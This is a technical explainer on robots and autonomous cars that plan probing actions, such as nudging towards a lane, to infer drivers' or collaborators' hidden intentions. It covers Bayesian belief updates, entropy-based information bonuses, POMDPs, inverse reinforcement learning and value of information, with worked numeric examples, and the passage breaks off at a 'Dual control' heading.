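# Robots that act to find out what people intend, and learning such objectives from human behaviour

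## Background on beliefs, information and the inference of intentions

A driver on a busy motorway wants to change lanes, but there is a car alongside. Some drivers would brake to make room and others never would, and the car's position and speed don't show which kind of driver is in it. So the driver who wants to change lanes edges over a little and watches, then takes the gap if the other car drops back or returns to the middle of the lane if it holds its speed, having lost a second or two. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) started from this scene in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* and set out to have a robot plan such moves for itself. The move is a *probing action*, which the robot chooses because different kinds of people would react to it differently. Research on probing belongs to human-robot interaction, the part of robotics concerned with machines that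 work among people. It relies heavily on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from their behaviour.

Human drivers constantly exchange this sort of information. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe drivers who reduce their uncertainty about each other through small changes in speed or path. They add that even a driver with no wish to communicate reveals some information through the car's position and speed.

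### People as moving obstacles

A car's sensors can measure the positions and speeds of its neighbours, but Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, note that a planner can only infer aggressiveness and intention indirectly. The *human internal state* is whatever the robot cannot observe about a person, such as a goal, a preference, a driving style or a level of attention. It can be a single label, such as attentive or distracted. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulated freeway, it is a list of numbers for each driver, including a politeness factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much the driver cares about slowing other people down. They class uncertainty about these numbers as reducible through learning, unlike noise, which more knowledge cannot remove.

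Many planners do not try to reduce their uncertainty about what people intend. They forecast each person's path and then look for a route that avoids all the forecasts. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, describe the predicted paths as fixed inputs. A robot that plans this way never expects anyone to make room for it, so it waits too long. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the examples of cars that never get to merge onto a highway and cars that get stuck at four-way stops. The extreme case is called the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is dense enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, argued that a robot can avoid this if it anticipates that people will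 cooperate.

A robot's performance in a crowd drops well before the robot freezes. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) cites crowd experiments in which a robot's performance fell threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while in other experiments robots came to a halt only at 0.55. The paper also gives an example with just one pedestrian. A robot and a person approach a door from opposite sides, and the door is wide enough for both. The robot predicts that the person will walk straight through without giving way, so it dodges, when the person would probably have moved over.

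Something like this seems to have happened on real streets. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that early Waymo robotaxis always let the other driver go first when both reached a four-way stop together. The company has since made them "confidently assertive", and a product director there told her that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. But nothing in her account suggests that the cars act assertively to find out anything about other drivers.

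A robot that hangs back loses time and also learns less about what people intend, because an aggressive driver with an empty road ahead looks much like a timid one. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) compares a planner's probing and non-probing plans for the same merge. The non-probing plans barely influence the surrounding cars and leave their intent ambiguous, so the robot car drives too conservatively. A planner with fixed forecasts cannot even identify which actions would be more revealing, because it predicts that people will do the same thing whatever the robot does.

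### Beliefs, entropy and information gain

To do better, the robot needs a way to record what it does not know. Its *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible internal states. Write $\theta$ for the internal state and $b(\theta)$ for the belief. The robot takes an action $u_R$ in some physical situation $x$, the person responds with $u_H$, and Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

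$$b'(\theta)=\frac{b(\theta)\,P(u_H\mid x,u_R,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}b(\theta')\,P(u_H\mid x,u_R,\theta')}$$

The new probability of each type is its old probability multiplied by how likely that type was to react this way, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Probing works because this likelihood depends on the robot's own action $u_R$.

As an invented example, suppose drivers are either yielding or unyielding, and the robot starts at 50% for each. If the robot nudges towards the other lane, a yielding driver brakes with probability 0.8 and an unyielding one with probability 0.1. The robot's belief that the driver is yielding rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%, if the driver brakes, and falls to about 18% otherwise. If the robot instead stays where it is, a yielding driver eases off with probability 0.10 and an unyielding one with probability 0.05. The driver will very probably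 not ease off, in which case the belief only moves from 50% to about 49%.

Entropy turns these differences into one number. The entropy of a belief is

$$H(b)=-\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)$$

and with base-2 logarithms its unit is the bit. An even choice between two types has an entropy of exactly one bit. A 90–10 belief has 0.47 bits, and certainty has none. *Information gain* is the fall in entropy after an observation, $H(b)-H(b')$. Since the robot has to choose its action before it sees the reaction, what it can plan with is the expected gain, averaged over the possible reactions. In the example the nudge has an expected gain of about 0.40 bits. Staying put has less than 0.01.

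A robot that updates its belief from whatever the person happens to do, without acting to learn more, is doing *passive estimation*. It uses the same update rule as a probing robot, and may apply it correctly, but it gets less informative data.

A single observation can also raise the entropy, even though the expected information gain is never negative. If the robot is 90% sure the driver will yield and then sees no braking after a nudge, its belief drops to 67% and its entropy nearly doubles. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a lane merge in which the car's belief changes direction several times. It shifts towards "aggressive" after the first probe and returns to "neutral" after the driver's next change of speed. With further probing the driver yields, and "cooperative" becomes the most likely type. Unlike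 in the arithmetic above, the probing also pushed the driver towards yielding. Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver's internal state stays fixed during the encounter, but they acknowledge that a defensive driver could turn aggressive when probed.

### Where the likelihoods come from

Bayes' rule needs to know how each type of person would react, and the usual source is a model of choice. The *noisily rational model* assumes that a person chooses an action with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward:

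$$P(u_H\mid x,u_R,\theta)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,R_\theta(x,u_R,u_H)\big)$$

Here $R_\theta$ is the reward that a person of type $\theta$ gets from acting in that way, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If the rewards of two actions differ by one unit, the person takes the better action 50% of the time at $\beta=0$, 73% at $\beta=1$ and 95% at $\beta=3$. Li and colleagues follow a common convention and fix $\beta$ at 1, because doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot determine both $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards.

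The reward is usually a weighted sum, $R=w_1f_1+w_2f_2+\dots+w_kf_k$. Each $f$ is a *reward feature*, a measurable quantity such as speed or distance, and its weight determines how much it matters. Li and colleagues describe a driver with nine features, including speed, acceleration and the time gap to the car in front. Another of the nine measures the braking that the driver's manoeuvre would force on others. It is a *social reward feature*, one that depends on another person's interests, behaviour or beliefs, or on one's own uncertainty about that person.

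*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) estimates the reward that would make a set of demonstrations, or recorded sequences of human behaviour, likely. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for good behaviour given a reward. Dragan notes that the belief update above already amounts to a Bayesian form of IRL when the robot has watched a whole trajectory and the unknown $\theta$ is the person's reward. Arora and Doshi (2018) explain in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour if people are assumed to act optimally. The noisily rational model rules out this reward, because under that model a zero reward would imply that people act at random.

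All of this depends on people being noisy in roughly the way the model assumes, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. One hazard is setting $\beta$ too high. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that the robot grows more confident as its assumed $\beta$ rises, however rational the person actually is, and in simulations guessing too high did more harm than guessing too low. Systematic error is worse. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person in a grid world who walks to a poor reward nearby because a much better one lies beyond the few steps the person looks ahead. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. In those simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality reduced accuracy far more than the irrationality itself did when the robot knew about it. Laidlaw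 and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, conclude that if the model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the right reward from behaviour alone. This general problem is called *model misspecification*, and it occurs when no reward or behaviour the robot considers possible matches the real person. Bayes' rule does not correct it, because the probabilities still add up to one even when every possibility the robot considers is wrong.

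### Planning with a hidden state

Knowing how much an action would reveal does not settle whether to take it. The standard framework for that decision is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, some part of which the robot cannot see; a set of actions; probabilities for how each action changes the state; probabilities for what the robot will observe; and a reward. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's freeway the state includes every car's position, speed and driver type, and the robot observes all of it except the types. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible belief, and the best policy satisfies

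$$V(b)=\max_a\Big[R(b,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b')\Big]$$

where $V(b)$ is the total reward the robot can expect from belief $b$, $o$ is an observation, $b'$ is the belief after it, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Information has no term of its own in this equation. It counts through $V(b')$: an action that earns nothing now can still be the best one if it leads to beliefs from which the robot does better later. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, give the example of a car that slows at an intersection without signals to learn what the others intend, and gets across sooner as a result.

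In a textbook puzzle, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. The agent's reward is 10 for opening the treasure's door, −100 for opening the tiger's, and −1 for listening, which reveals the treasure's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at random gives an average reward of −45. After one listen, opening the door that seems safer still averages −6.5. After two listens that agree, the agent is 97% sure, and opening that door averages about +6.7. Listening is therefore worthwhile, even though the reward includes no bonus for it.

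Solving a POMDP exactly is usually infeasible. One standard method keeps a list of candidate plans, each specifying what to do after every possible observation. For the tiger puzzle, with three actions and two observations, the list grows in the worst case from 3 plans for one step to 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Discarding the useless plans helps, but Lauri and colleagues still put the limit of exact methods at a few dozen states. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, recalls that most benchmark problems once had fewer than 30 states and took the best algorithms many hours. The breakthrough came from planning only for a sample of beliefs the robot might plausibly reach. The first solver to demonstrate this approach handled a problem with 870 states in about 50 hours. Later solvers plan while the robot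 is operating, from its current belief only.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer used a solver of that later kind for three rapid lane changes in simulation. Compared with planners that treated the drivers' types as irreducible noise, it typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. It did as well as or better than QMDP, a method that needs less computation and plans as though all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. QMDP never acts in order to learn, so where the two performed equally well, the benefit came from keeping a belief about the drivers' types, and acting to learn added little.

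Many robots that work with people use approximations like QMDP. They plan with their current belief and update it after each step, but never plan actions to improve it. Sadigh and colleagues recognized that this removes the only part of the POMDP that produces probing, and their 2016 algorithm restores probing by rewarding the robot directly for expected information gain.

### Two uses of human data

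A robot can learn a reward from human behaviour to predict what a person will do, as a merging car must for the driver behind it, or to do what a person wants, as a kitchen robot must. Both uses can rely on the same equations, and Arora and Doshi divide the applications of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) between them. Some applications predict another agent's behaviour, as when researchers modelled the routes taxi drivers choose. In others, the machine acts on the learned reward itself. For example, engineers estimated an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, then trained a helicopter to fly by them.

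Dragan's work infers human objectives for two purposes. Her driving experiments use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn a reward for the human driver, and the car uses that reward only to anticipate the driver's reactions while it serves its own passenger's interest in getting somewhere. For a robot meant to help someone, she argues that the robot's objective is part of that person's internal state, and that the robot should estimate it from whatever the person provides, including corrections and orders.

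A robot that wrongly predicts what a driver will do usually sees contrary evidence within seconds, but one that has learned the wrong objective may never see any, since it can pursue that objective competently. The data differ too, because people who know that a robot is learning from them may stop acting normally and start to teach. In one of Dragan's examples, an expert goes straight to the nearer of two equally good spots, so a robot watching never learns that the other is good. A teacher would visit both to show the robot that they are good.

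The distinction matters most for social reward features. Suppose IRL shows that drivers put some weight on finding out about one another. A car could use that result to recognise when a driver drifting towards it is testing it. But a good fit to the recordings does not show that the car should give the same weight to finding out about others.

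## Rewarding a robot for actions that reveal intentions

Sadigh and colleagues gave the robot car's reward function an *information bonus*, a term that rewards the robot for what it expects to learn. They set the size of the bonus themselves rather than estimating how much human drivers value finding out about one another. The planner then computed which movements would earn it.

### The reward

At each step the robot acts, the person responds, and the physical situation changes:

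$$x_{t+1}=f_H\big(f_R(x_t,u_R^t),\,u_H^t\big)$$

The functions $f_R$ and $f_H$ describe how each driver's steering and acceleration move the cars. With the internal state $\theta$ hidden, planning is a POMDP that is out of reach for continuous steering and speed, so Sadigh and colleagues replaced the robot's reward with the fall in entropy at each step:

$$r_R=H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})$$

Over a plan of $N$ steps, the intermediate entropies cancel, and the total information gain is $H(b_0)-H(b_N)$. Since $H(b_0)$ is fixed, the robot maximises its expected gain by ending the plan with the lowest expected entropy. A step can leave the robot more uncertain if a later step in the same plan resolves that uncertainty. The lane-merging controller in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* chooses probes by directly minimising the expected future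 entropy of its belief.

A car with no other reward would have no reason to avoid a crash, so the full reward adds the task:

$$r_R=H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\,r_{\text{goal}}(x_t,u_R,u_H,b_t)$$

Here $r_{\text{goal}}$ covers things like avoiding collisions and making progress, and $\lambda$ sets how much information the robot will give up for one unit of $r_{\text{goal}}$. A large $\lambda$ means less probing. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), moves $\lambda$ to the entropy term, where a large value means more probing. In both versions the researchers chose $\lambda$ by experiment. Choosing it in a more principled way is part of the question of when probing is worthwhile.

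This makes safety one term in a weighted sum, which is a weak guarantee. Sadigh reports that the car's ordinary reward, which traded safety against reaching a goal, sometimes brought it dangerously close to the human's car, and in some cases led to collisions or took it off the road. Wang and colleagues object that the safety limits in this kind of planner stay the same however unsure the robot is about the person. A robot that doesn't know whether the other driver is paying attention should presumably leave more room than one that is nearly certain.

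### Predicting how each kind of person would respond

To find the expected entropy at the end of a plan, the robot has to predict reactions to movements it has not made yet. For each candidate plan $u_R$, now a whole sequence of actions, and for each internal state $\theta$, it looks for the response that would serve that kind of person best:

$$u_H^{\theta}(x_0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_H^{\theta}(x_t,u_R^t,u_H^t)$$

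It then updates its belief along each predicted future, using the noisily rational model for the likelihoods, and averages the results with its present probabilities as weights:

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}\sum_\theta b_0(\theta)\,R_R\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^{\theta}(x_0,u_R)\big)$$

$R_R$ is the robot's total reward over the $N$ steps. The robot carries out only the first step of the best plan, watches what the person does, updates its belief and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

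The method depends on $r_H^\theta$, the reward of each kind of person. Sadigh and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn the reward of one generic driver from people driving in a simulator among cars that followed set routes. The reward features covered staying on the road and near the middle of the lane, speed, distance from other cars, and limits on steering and acceleration. They used this driver as the attentive one, and lowered the weight on avoiding collisions to get a distracted one. The researchers therefore specified the difference in behaviour that the robot looks for by hand, without data from distracted drivers. Sadigh describes a more general scheme that would use IRL to find clusters of driver types in many people's data, but leaves the automatic clustering to future work.

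### How the robot's action changes the response

Steering and acceleration are continuous, so the robot cannot try every plan. It starts with one and improves it by following the gradient, meaning the rate at which the total reward changes with each part of the plan. A change in the robot's plan affects the reward directly, and also by changing what the person does:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^{\theta}}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}$$

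The awkward factor is $\partial u_H^\theta/\partial u_R$, the change in the person's response per unit of change in the robot's plan. The response comes out of an optimisation, and there is no formula for it to differentiate. But at the person's best response, the person's own reward must be flat, because otherwise a slightly different response would be better:

$$\frac{\partial R_H^\theta}{\partial u_H}\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^{\theta}(x_0,u_R)\big)=0$$

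This stays true when the robot changes its plan a little, since the person moves to the new best response. Differentiating both sides with respect to $u_R$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 R_H^\theta}{\partial u_H^2}\,\frac{\partial u_H^{\theta}}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial^2 R_H^\theta}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}=0
\quad\Rightarrow\quad
\frac{\partial u_H^{\theta}}{\partial u_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H^\theta}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H^\theta}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

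This technique, called implicit differentiation, requires the robot to find the person's best response once for each plan it considers, but not again for every small variation of that plan.

A toy case in which each car's action is a single number illustrates the formula. Let $u_R$ be how far the robot edges over and $u_H$ how much the other driver slows, and suppose the driver's reward is $-u_H^2-w(u_R-u_H)^2$. The first term penalizes braking, and the second penalizes the danger of an intrusion that the driver has not made room for, where $w$ is how much the driver minds that danger. The second derivative with respect to $u_H$ is $-2(1+w)$ and the mixed derivative is $2w$, so the driver slows by $w/(1+w)$ for each unit of nudging. An attentive driver with $w=4$ slows by 0.8 units per unit, and a distracted one with $w=0.25$ by 0.2. Each extra unit of nudging therefore widens the gap between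 the two predicted reactions by 0.6, and if the robot stays where it is, the predicted reactions are the same. Bigger nudges are always more revealing here, and only the task reward keeps them small.

L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, uses the gradient to search for a plan, and in 2016 it ran at close to real-time speed. It finds the best plan near its starting point, so it may miss a better one elsewhere. The gradient is also accurate only for small changes. If a driver would brake for a small nudge but accelerate past a slightly larger one, the formula does not capture that abrupt change in response.

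The nested search becomes too slow with more people. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) moves the method from traffic to simulated crowds of pedestrians, where the internal state is a personality described by three numbers. A trained neural network predicts how a person with a given personality walks. The robot samples many candidate paths, predicts the crowd's motion for each and picks the best. The bonus is the fall in entropy summed over everyone the robot can see. To save time, the robot predicts each person's path from the average of the personalities it considers possible. This is a real disadvantage compared with the 2016 method, because the predicted behaviour of a person halfway between two types may fit both equally well, which can make a revealing path look useless.

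*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* also replaces the nested search, using a generative model that predicts the surrounding traffic from the robot car's plan.

### When the nudge stops paying

Suppose the robot assigns equal probabilities to the driver beside it being attentive or distracted. If the robot nudges towards the other lane, an attentive driver slows with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. If it stays in its lane, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1.

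After a nudge, the driver slows with probability 0.55, and the robot's belief that the driver is attentive rises to 82%, leaving an entropy of 0.68 bits. If the driver doesn't slow, the belief falls to 11%, leaving 0.50 bits. The average entropy after a nudge is therefore 0.60 bits, down from 1, so the robot gains 0.40 bits of information by nudging. It gains 0.01 bits by staying put. Suppose the nudge reduces the task reward by 0.3 units and $\lambda$ is 1.

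| Belief that the driver is attentive | Expected gain from nudging (bits) | Expected gain from staying (bits) | Nudging, less its cost of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 82% | 0.26 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| 95% | 0.09 | under 0.01 | −0.21 |

The robot nudges once and then stops, whether or not the driver slows. If the driver slows, the belief is 82% and a second nudge would gain only 0.26 bits, less than the penalty for nudging. If the driver does not slow, the belief is 11% and a second nudge would gain 0.16 bits. With a penalty of 0.2, the robot would nudge again at 82%, but a second slowing would take the belief to 95%, where another nudge would gain less than the penalty. The robot needs no separate rule for when to stop probing, because the bonus shrinks as the belief becomes more certain. The planner that Wang and colleagues tested in simulated merges shows the same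 pattern, as its information gain per step peaks sharply early on and then declines.

The shrinking bonus also determines whom the robot probes in a crowd. When Ji and colleagues' simulated robot meets two people, one it already knows well and one it knows nothing about, it tends to turn towards the stranger. It does so because another encounter with the familiar person would hardly lower the entropy, not because anyone programmed it to prefer strangers.

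The value $\lambda=1$ means little by itself, because its effect depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural rather than base-2 logarithms, the first nudge would gain 0.28 units instead of 0.40, and the same robot would never nudge with the same $\lambda$.

The 2016 planner updates its beliefs as though people respond noisily, but when it looks ahead it assumes each type of person will make a single best response. In the example, it would plan as if attentive drivers always slowed for a nudge and distracted ones never did. At even odds this hardly matters, since the predicted gain is 0.41 bits instead of 0.40. But when the robot is 95% sure of the driver's type, the predicted gain is 0.16 bits and the correct figure is 0.09. If each nudge carried a penalty of 0.12, the robot would keep probing the driver even though the correct expected gain was smaller than the penalty.

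### What the method takes for granted

In these equations, the person responds optimally to the robot's whole plan, including the part the robot has not carried out yet. In her thesis, Sadigh arrives at this by simplifying a game in which neither player knows the other's reward. She does not solve the full game because the computation is prohibitive, it is unclear which of several equilibria to choose, and people do not solve games in everyday tasks. In her simpler model, the person extrapolates the robot's plan from what it has done so far and then does whatever is best given that plan. She then sets the person's guess equal to the robot's actual plan, arguing that the horizon is short enough for people to extrapolate well.

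Game theorists call this arrangement, in which a leader commits and a follower adapts, a Stackelberg competition. It assumes that the person does not probe back or bluff, and Sadigh says it would certainly not work well in adversarial situations. It could also mislead a robot among friendly drivers, because an attentive driver who did not see the nudge coming will slow late and so look distracted.

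The assumption of a fixed internal state is also doubtful, since probing can change how a driver behaves. At the simulated intersection in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering*, the other driver interprets the car's small probes as a commitment to cross first, and yields. A robot that concluded the driver was cooperative would correctly predict the yielding, which is enough to cross the intersection, but it would have learned less about how that driver behaves when not probed.

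The method also needs a reward function for every kind of person the robot might encounter. If the robot's model of people is inaccurate, the bonus for revealing intentions can reward it for becoming certain of a wrong answer.

The same derivation also works for hidden variables other than attentiveness and for gentler probes. In another of Sadigh's simulations, the robot car tries to find out whether the driver alongside means to merge into its lane. Each possible goal is a reward feature, and each $\theta$ puts weight on only one of them. The robot slows slightly and moves away to make room, because a driver who wants to merge will then start to move over. The driver finishes the merge sooner than with a passive robot, although the robot is not rewarded for helping. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the journal version of this work,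 emphasise that such behaviour comes from the optimisation without hand-coded signals.

### Other ways to measure what an action reveals

Entropy is one of several possible measures, and *Active Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review that also covers robots mapping their surroundings or estimating the shapes of objects, treats the choice of measure as a basic design decision. In *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), Palafox, Li and colleagues complain that researchers have derived a custom cost function for each combination of model, belief update and planner, and they propose a common framework.

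Some methods measure how much of the space of possible rewards an observation would rule out. Others compare the behaviour that each hypothesis predicts, and choose the action that makes the two most similar predictions as different as possible. Li and colleagues point out that this pairwise distance captures only part of the information gain. For example, if there are three equally likely kinds of driver, a nudge might make the first kind brake while the other two hold their speed. The predictions for those two are identical, so the nudge scores zero, even though it would reveal whether the driver is of the first kind, a gain of 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.58.

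Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, reward the robot for changing its mind. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current belief $b$ and the belief $b'$ that the robot expects to hold after acting:

$$D_{JS}(b,b')=\tfrac12\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log\frac{b(\theta)}{m(\theta)}+\tfrac12\sum_\theta b'(\theta)\log\frac{b'(\theta)}{m(\theta)},\qquad m=\tfrac12(b+b')$$

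The divergence is zero when the beliefs are the same and grows as they move apart. It differs most clearly from entropy after a surprise. If the robot in the nudge example is 95% sure that the driver is attentive and the driver then fails to slow, the belief drops to 70%. Entropy rises, so the 2016 reward for that outcome is −0.59 bits. The divergence gives a reward of 0.08 because the belief has moved.

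Most of this apparent disagreement about whether surprises are good disappears on averaging. The expected fall in entropy exactly equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old, which is closely related to the quantity above. So a planner that averages correctly over all reactions already values actions that could change its belief. Wang, Lyu and Dolan also prove that their measure is bounded, and say that this allows them to add a safety term. Entropy is also bounded whenever the list of types is finite.

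They differ more in how they limit probing. The car alternates between five seconds of passive observation and five seconds of probing, regardless of its current estimate. In one simulation, a driver who wants to go at 25 metres per second is following the robot car, which is going at 20. If the robot only observes, the driver appears content with 20, and after 50 seconds the robot's best estimate of the driver's desired speed is 19.86. With probing, the estimate is 23.56.

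### Critical decision points

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, start from situations instead of actions. They call a state a *critical decision point* if people with different goals would do different things next. Suppose a cook and a robot have fetched vegetables that could go into a salad or a stew. Whether the cook then puts the kale in the bowl or the pan will show which dish the cook is making.

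The robot begins with a list of goals $g_1,\dots,g_n$. For each goal it has a "policy bank", a set of realistic ways to pursue that goal, such as the different orders in which someone might add the ingredients of an omelette. Averaging over a bank gives $\bar\pi_g(a\mid s,h)$, the probability that a person with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ after history $h$. The disagreement at a state adds up the differences between every pair of goals:

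$$M(s,h)=\sum_{1\le i<j\le n} D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot\mid s,h),\,\bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot\mid s,h)\big)$$

The state is a critical decision point if $M$ exceeds a chosen threshold. $D$ can be any symmetric measure of difference between two sets of probabilities. One option is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sets assign to the same event. By this measure, the state after the nudge scores 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2, and the state after staying put scores 0.1. Another option is to count the policies that diverge. Ghose and colleagues give an example in which four goals call for four different moves, and they score that state 4. Total variation would score it 6, one for each pair, so the threshold has to be chosen for a particular $D$.

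To plan, the robot builds a tree of its own possible moves and the person's likely replies. It scores each end point on task progress and disagreement, takes the first step towards the best one, and replans after the person moves. The cooking version follows the five most likely actions at each of four levels, giving up to 625 end points. As printed, the general algorithm minimises a quantity that rises with $M$, which would steer the robot away from critical decision points, but it is clear from the explanation that it should do the reverse.

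The robot can reach such a state without provoking anyone. In the kitchen, it prefers actions that suit many recipes, such as fetching a spoon or water. As these general steps run out, the cook has to take a specific one. If the likely dishes are a parfait and porridge, the robot gets the spoon, and the cook then reaches for either the sugar or the salt.

### Does planning by entropy explore too much?

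The value that an entropy-based planner gives to a state changes with the robot's uncertainty. Ghose and colleagues argue that the robot may therefore over-explore states it is unsure about, even when those states are unlikely to reveal the person's goal. $M$ depends only on how much the goals disagree, so it gives a state the same value whatever the robot currently believes.

This is hard to accept for expected information gain as the 2016 equations define it. If people would do the same thing next whatever their goal, Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged, and the gain is zero however uncertain the robot is. The nudge example suggests the opposite. The nudge scores 0.7 on disagreement both at even odds and when the robot is 99.9% sure. A robot that valued $M$ as highly as bits, with a penalty of 0.3 per nudge, would never stop nudging.

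$M$ also counts every pair of goals equally, regardless of how probable each goal is. Thirty recipes make 435 pairs, but once only two recipes remain plausible, only one pair matters. The history $h$ helps to the extent that it changes what the policies predict.

Ghose and colleagues did not rely on $M$ alone either. In the kitchen task, their score includes a term that uses cosine similarity to compare the belief after the actions so far with the belief after a proposed sequence of actions, so the score depends on the current belief. They gave this term a weight of 10, against 1 for the generality of the actions. In their other task, a game of hide-and-seek, the robot computes the critical decision points in advance and tries to drive the hider towards the nearest one. The cost of each possible future is divided by the current probability of the strategy behind it, so it also depends on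 the current belief.

Their other, stronger complaint is that an entropy-based robot tries to become certain whether or not it is settling on the correct goal, and so commits too early. In one demonstration, the entropy-based robot fetched an onion when the cook was making a kale and tomato smoothie. If the robot's model of people is right, greater certainty does mean greater accuracy on average. But the kitchen robot got its beliefs from a neural network that identified the right recipe about 84% of the time on test sequences, and such a network's confident predictions are not guaranteed to be correct.

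The onion may have a simpler explanation. The proposed sequences fed into the network seem to include the robot's own moves. If so, the robot could become more confident in a recipe that uses onion by fetching an onion, before the cook had done anything. The 2016 derivation rules this out because the robot's belief changes only through the likelihood of the *person's* action.

The two planners also differ in their task rewards. The entropy-based version in the kitchen earns reward for helping with the most likely recipe, while Ghose and colleagues' own version earns it for actions that suit many recipes. Their experiments, in simulation and on physical robots, therefore test both differences at once.

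Critical decision points have a clear advantage when the robot can compute them in advance. A planner that looks five steps ahead can't account for the information it would gain at a junction ten steps away, but with a map of the critical decision points, it can start steering towards the junction now. This requires more assumptions than in 2016. The robot needs a policy bank for every goal and a world it can divide into discrete states, and the person must take turns, never wait, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout.

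## When probing a person is worth its cost

In the earlier example, a nudge towards a driver who was equally likely to be attentive or distracted gained 0.40 bits. The nudge would gain just as much, and receive the same information bonus, if the robot car were about to leave the motorway and had no reason to change lanes. Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018) object in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* that inferring intentions is not the end goal. They point out that a robot that maximises its own performance may ignore a person who doesn't affect it.

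### Paying only for better decisions

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, starts from a definition that Howard gave in 1966: the value of information is the reward a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved. For one observation $o$ before one decision, it is

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a R(b_o,a)-\max_a R(b,a)$$

where $b_o$ is the belief after seeing $o$. The first term is the average reward of deciding after the observation, and the second is the reward of deciding now. The difference is never negative, because a decision maker can always disregard the observation. It is zero if every possible observation leads to the same decision.

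Suppose the robot earns 10 by merging ahead of an attentive driver, loses 30 by merging ahead of a distracted one, and earns nothing by staying behind. If the two types are equally likely, merging averages −10, so the robot stays behind. If it nudges first, the driver slows 55% of the time. When that happens, the robot's belief that the driver is attentive rises to 82%, and merging averages 2.7. Nudging before deciding therefore raises the expected reward from 0 to 1.5. Knowing the driver's type for certain would raise it to 5.

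| Belief that the driver is attentive | Expected gain from one nudge (bits) | Rise in expected reward, before the nudge's own cost |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 82% | 0.26 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The nudge at 82% yields fewer bits than the nudge at 50% but is worth more than twice as much. At 82%, the robot would merge without the nudge, so seeing that the driver doesn't slow prevents a serious mistake. At 11%, the robot will stay behind however the driver reacts. No information bonus with a fixed $\lambda$ can match these values, because the bonus per bit would have to be zero at 11%, about 4 units at 50%, 14 at 82% and 3 at 95%.

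An ideal POMDP planner makes this comparison at every step and for all later decisions, so it needs no bonus. Wei shows that the value of information is non-negative in this setting, meaning that a planner that accounts for its own future learning has at least as much expected reward as one that plans as if it will learn nothing more.

The principle also applies to asking questions. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) presents a drone that works alongside a person and asks only about uncertainties critical to its decisions, such as whether it can get past an obstacle. It infers the person's current goal from their distance and direction of movement.

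### Dual control

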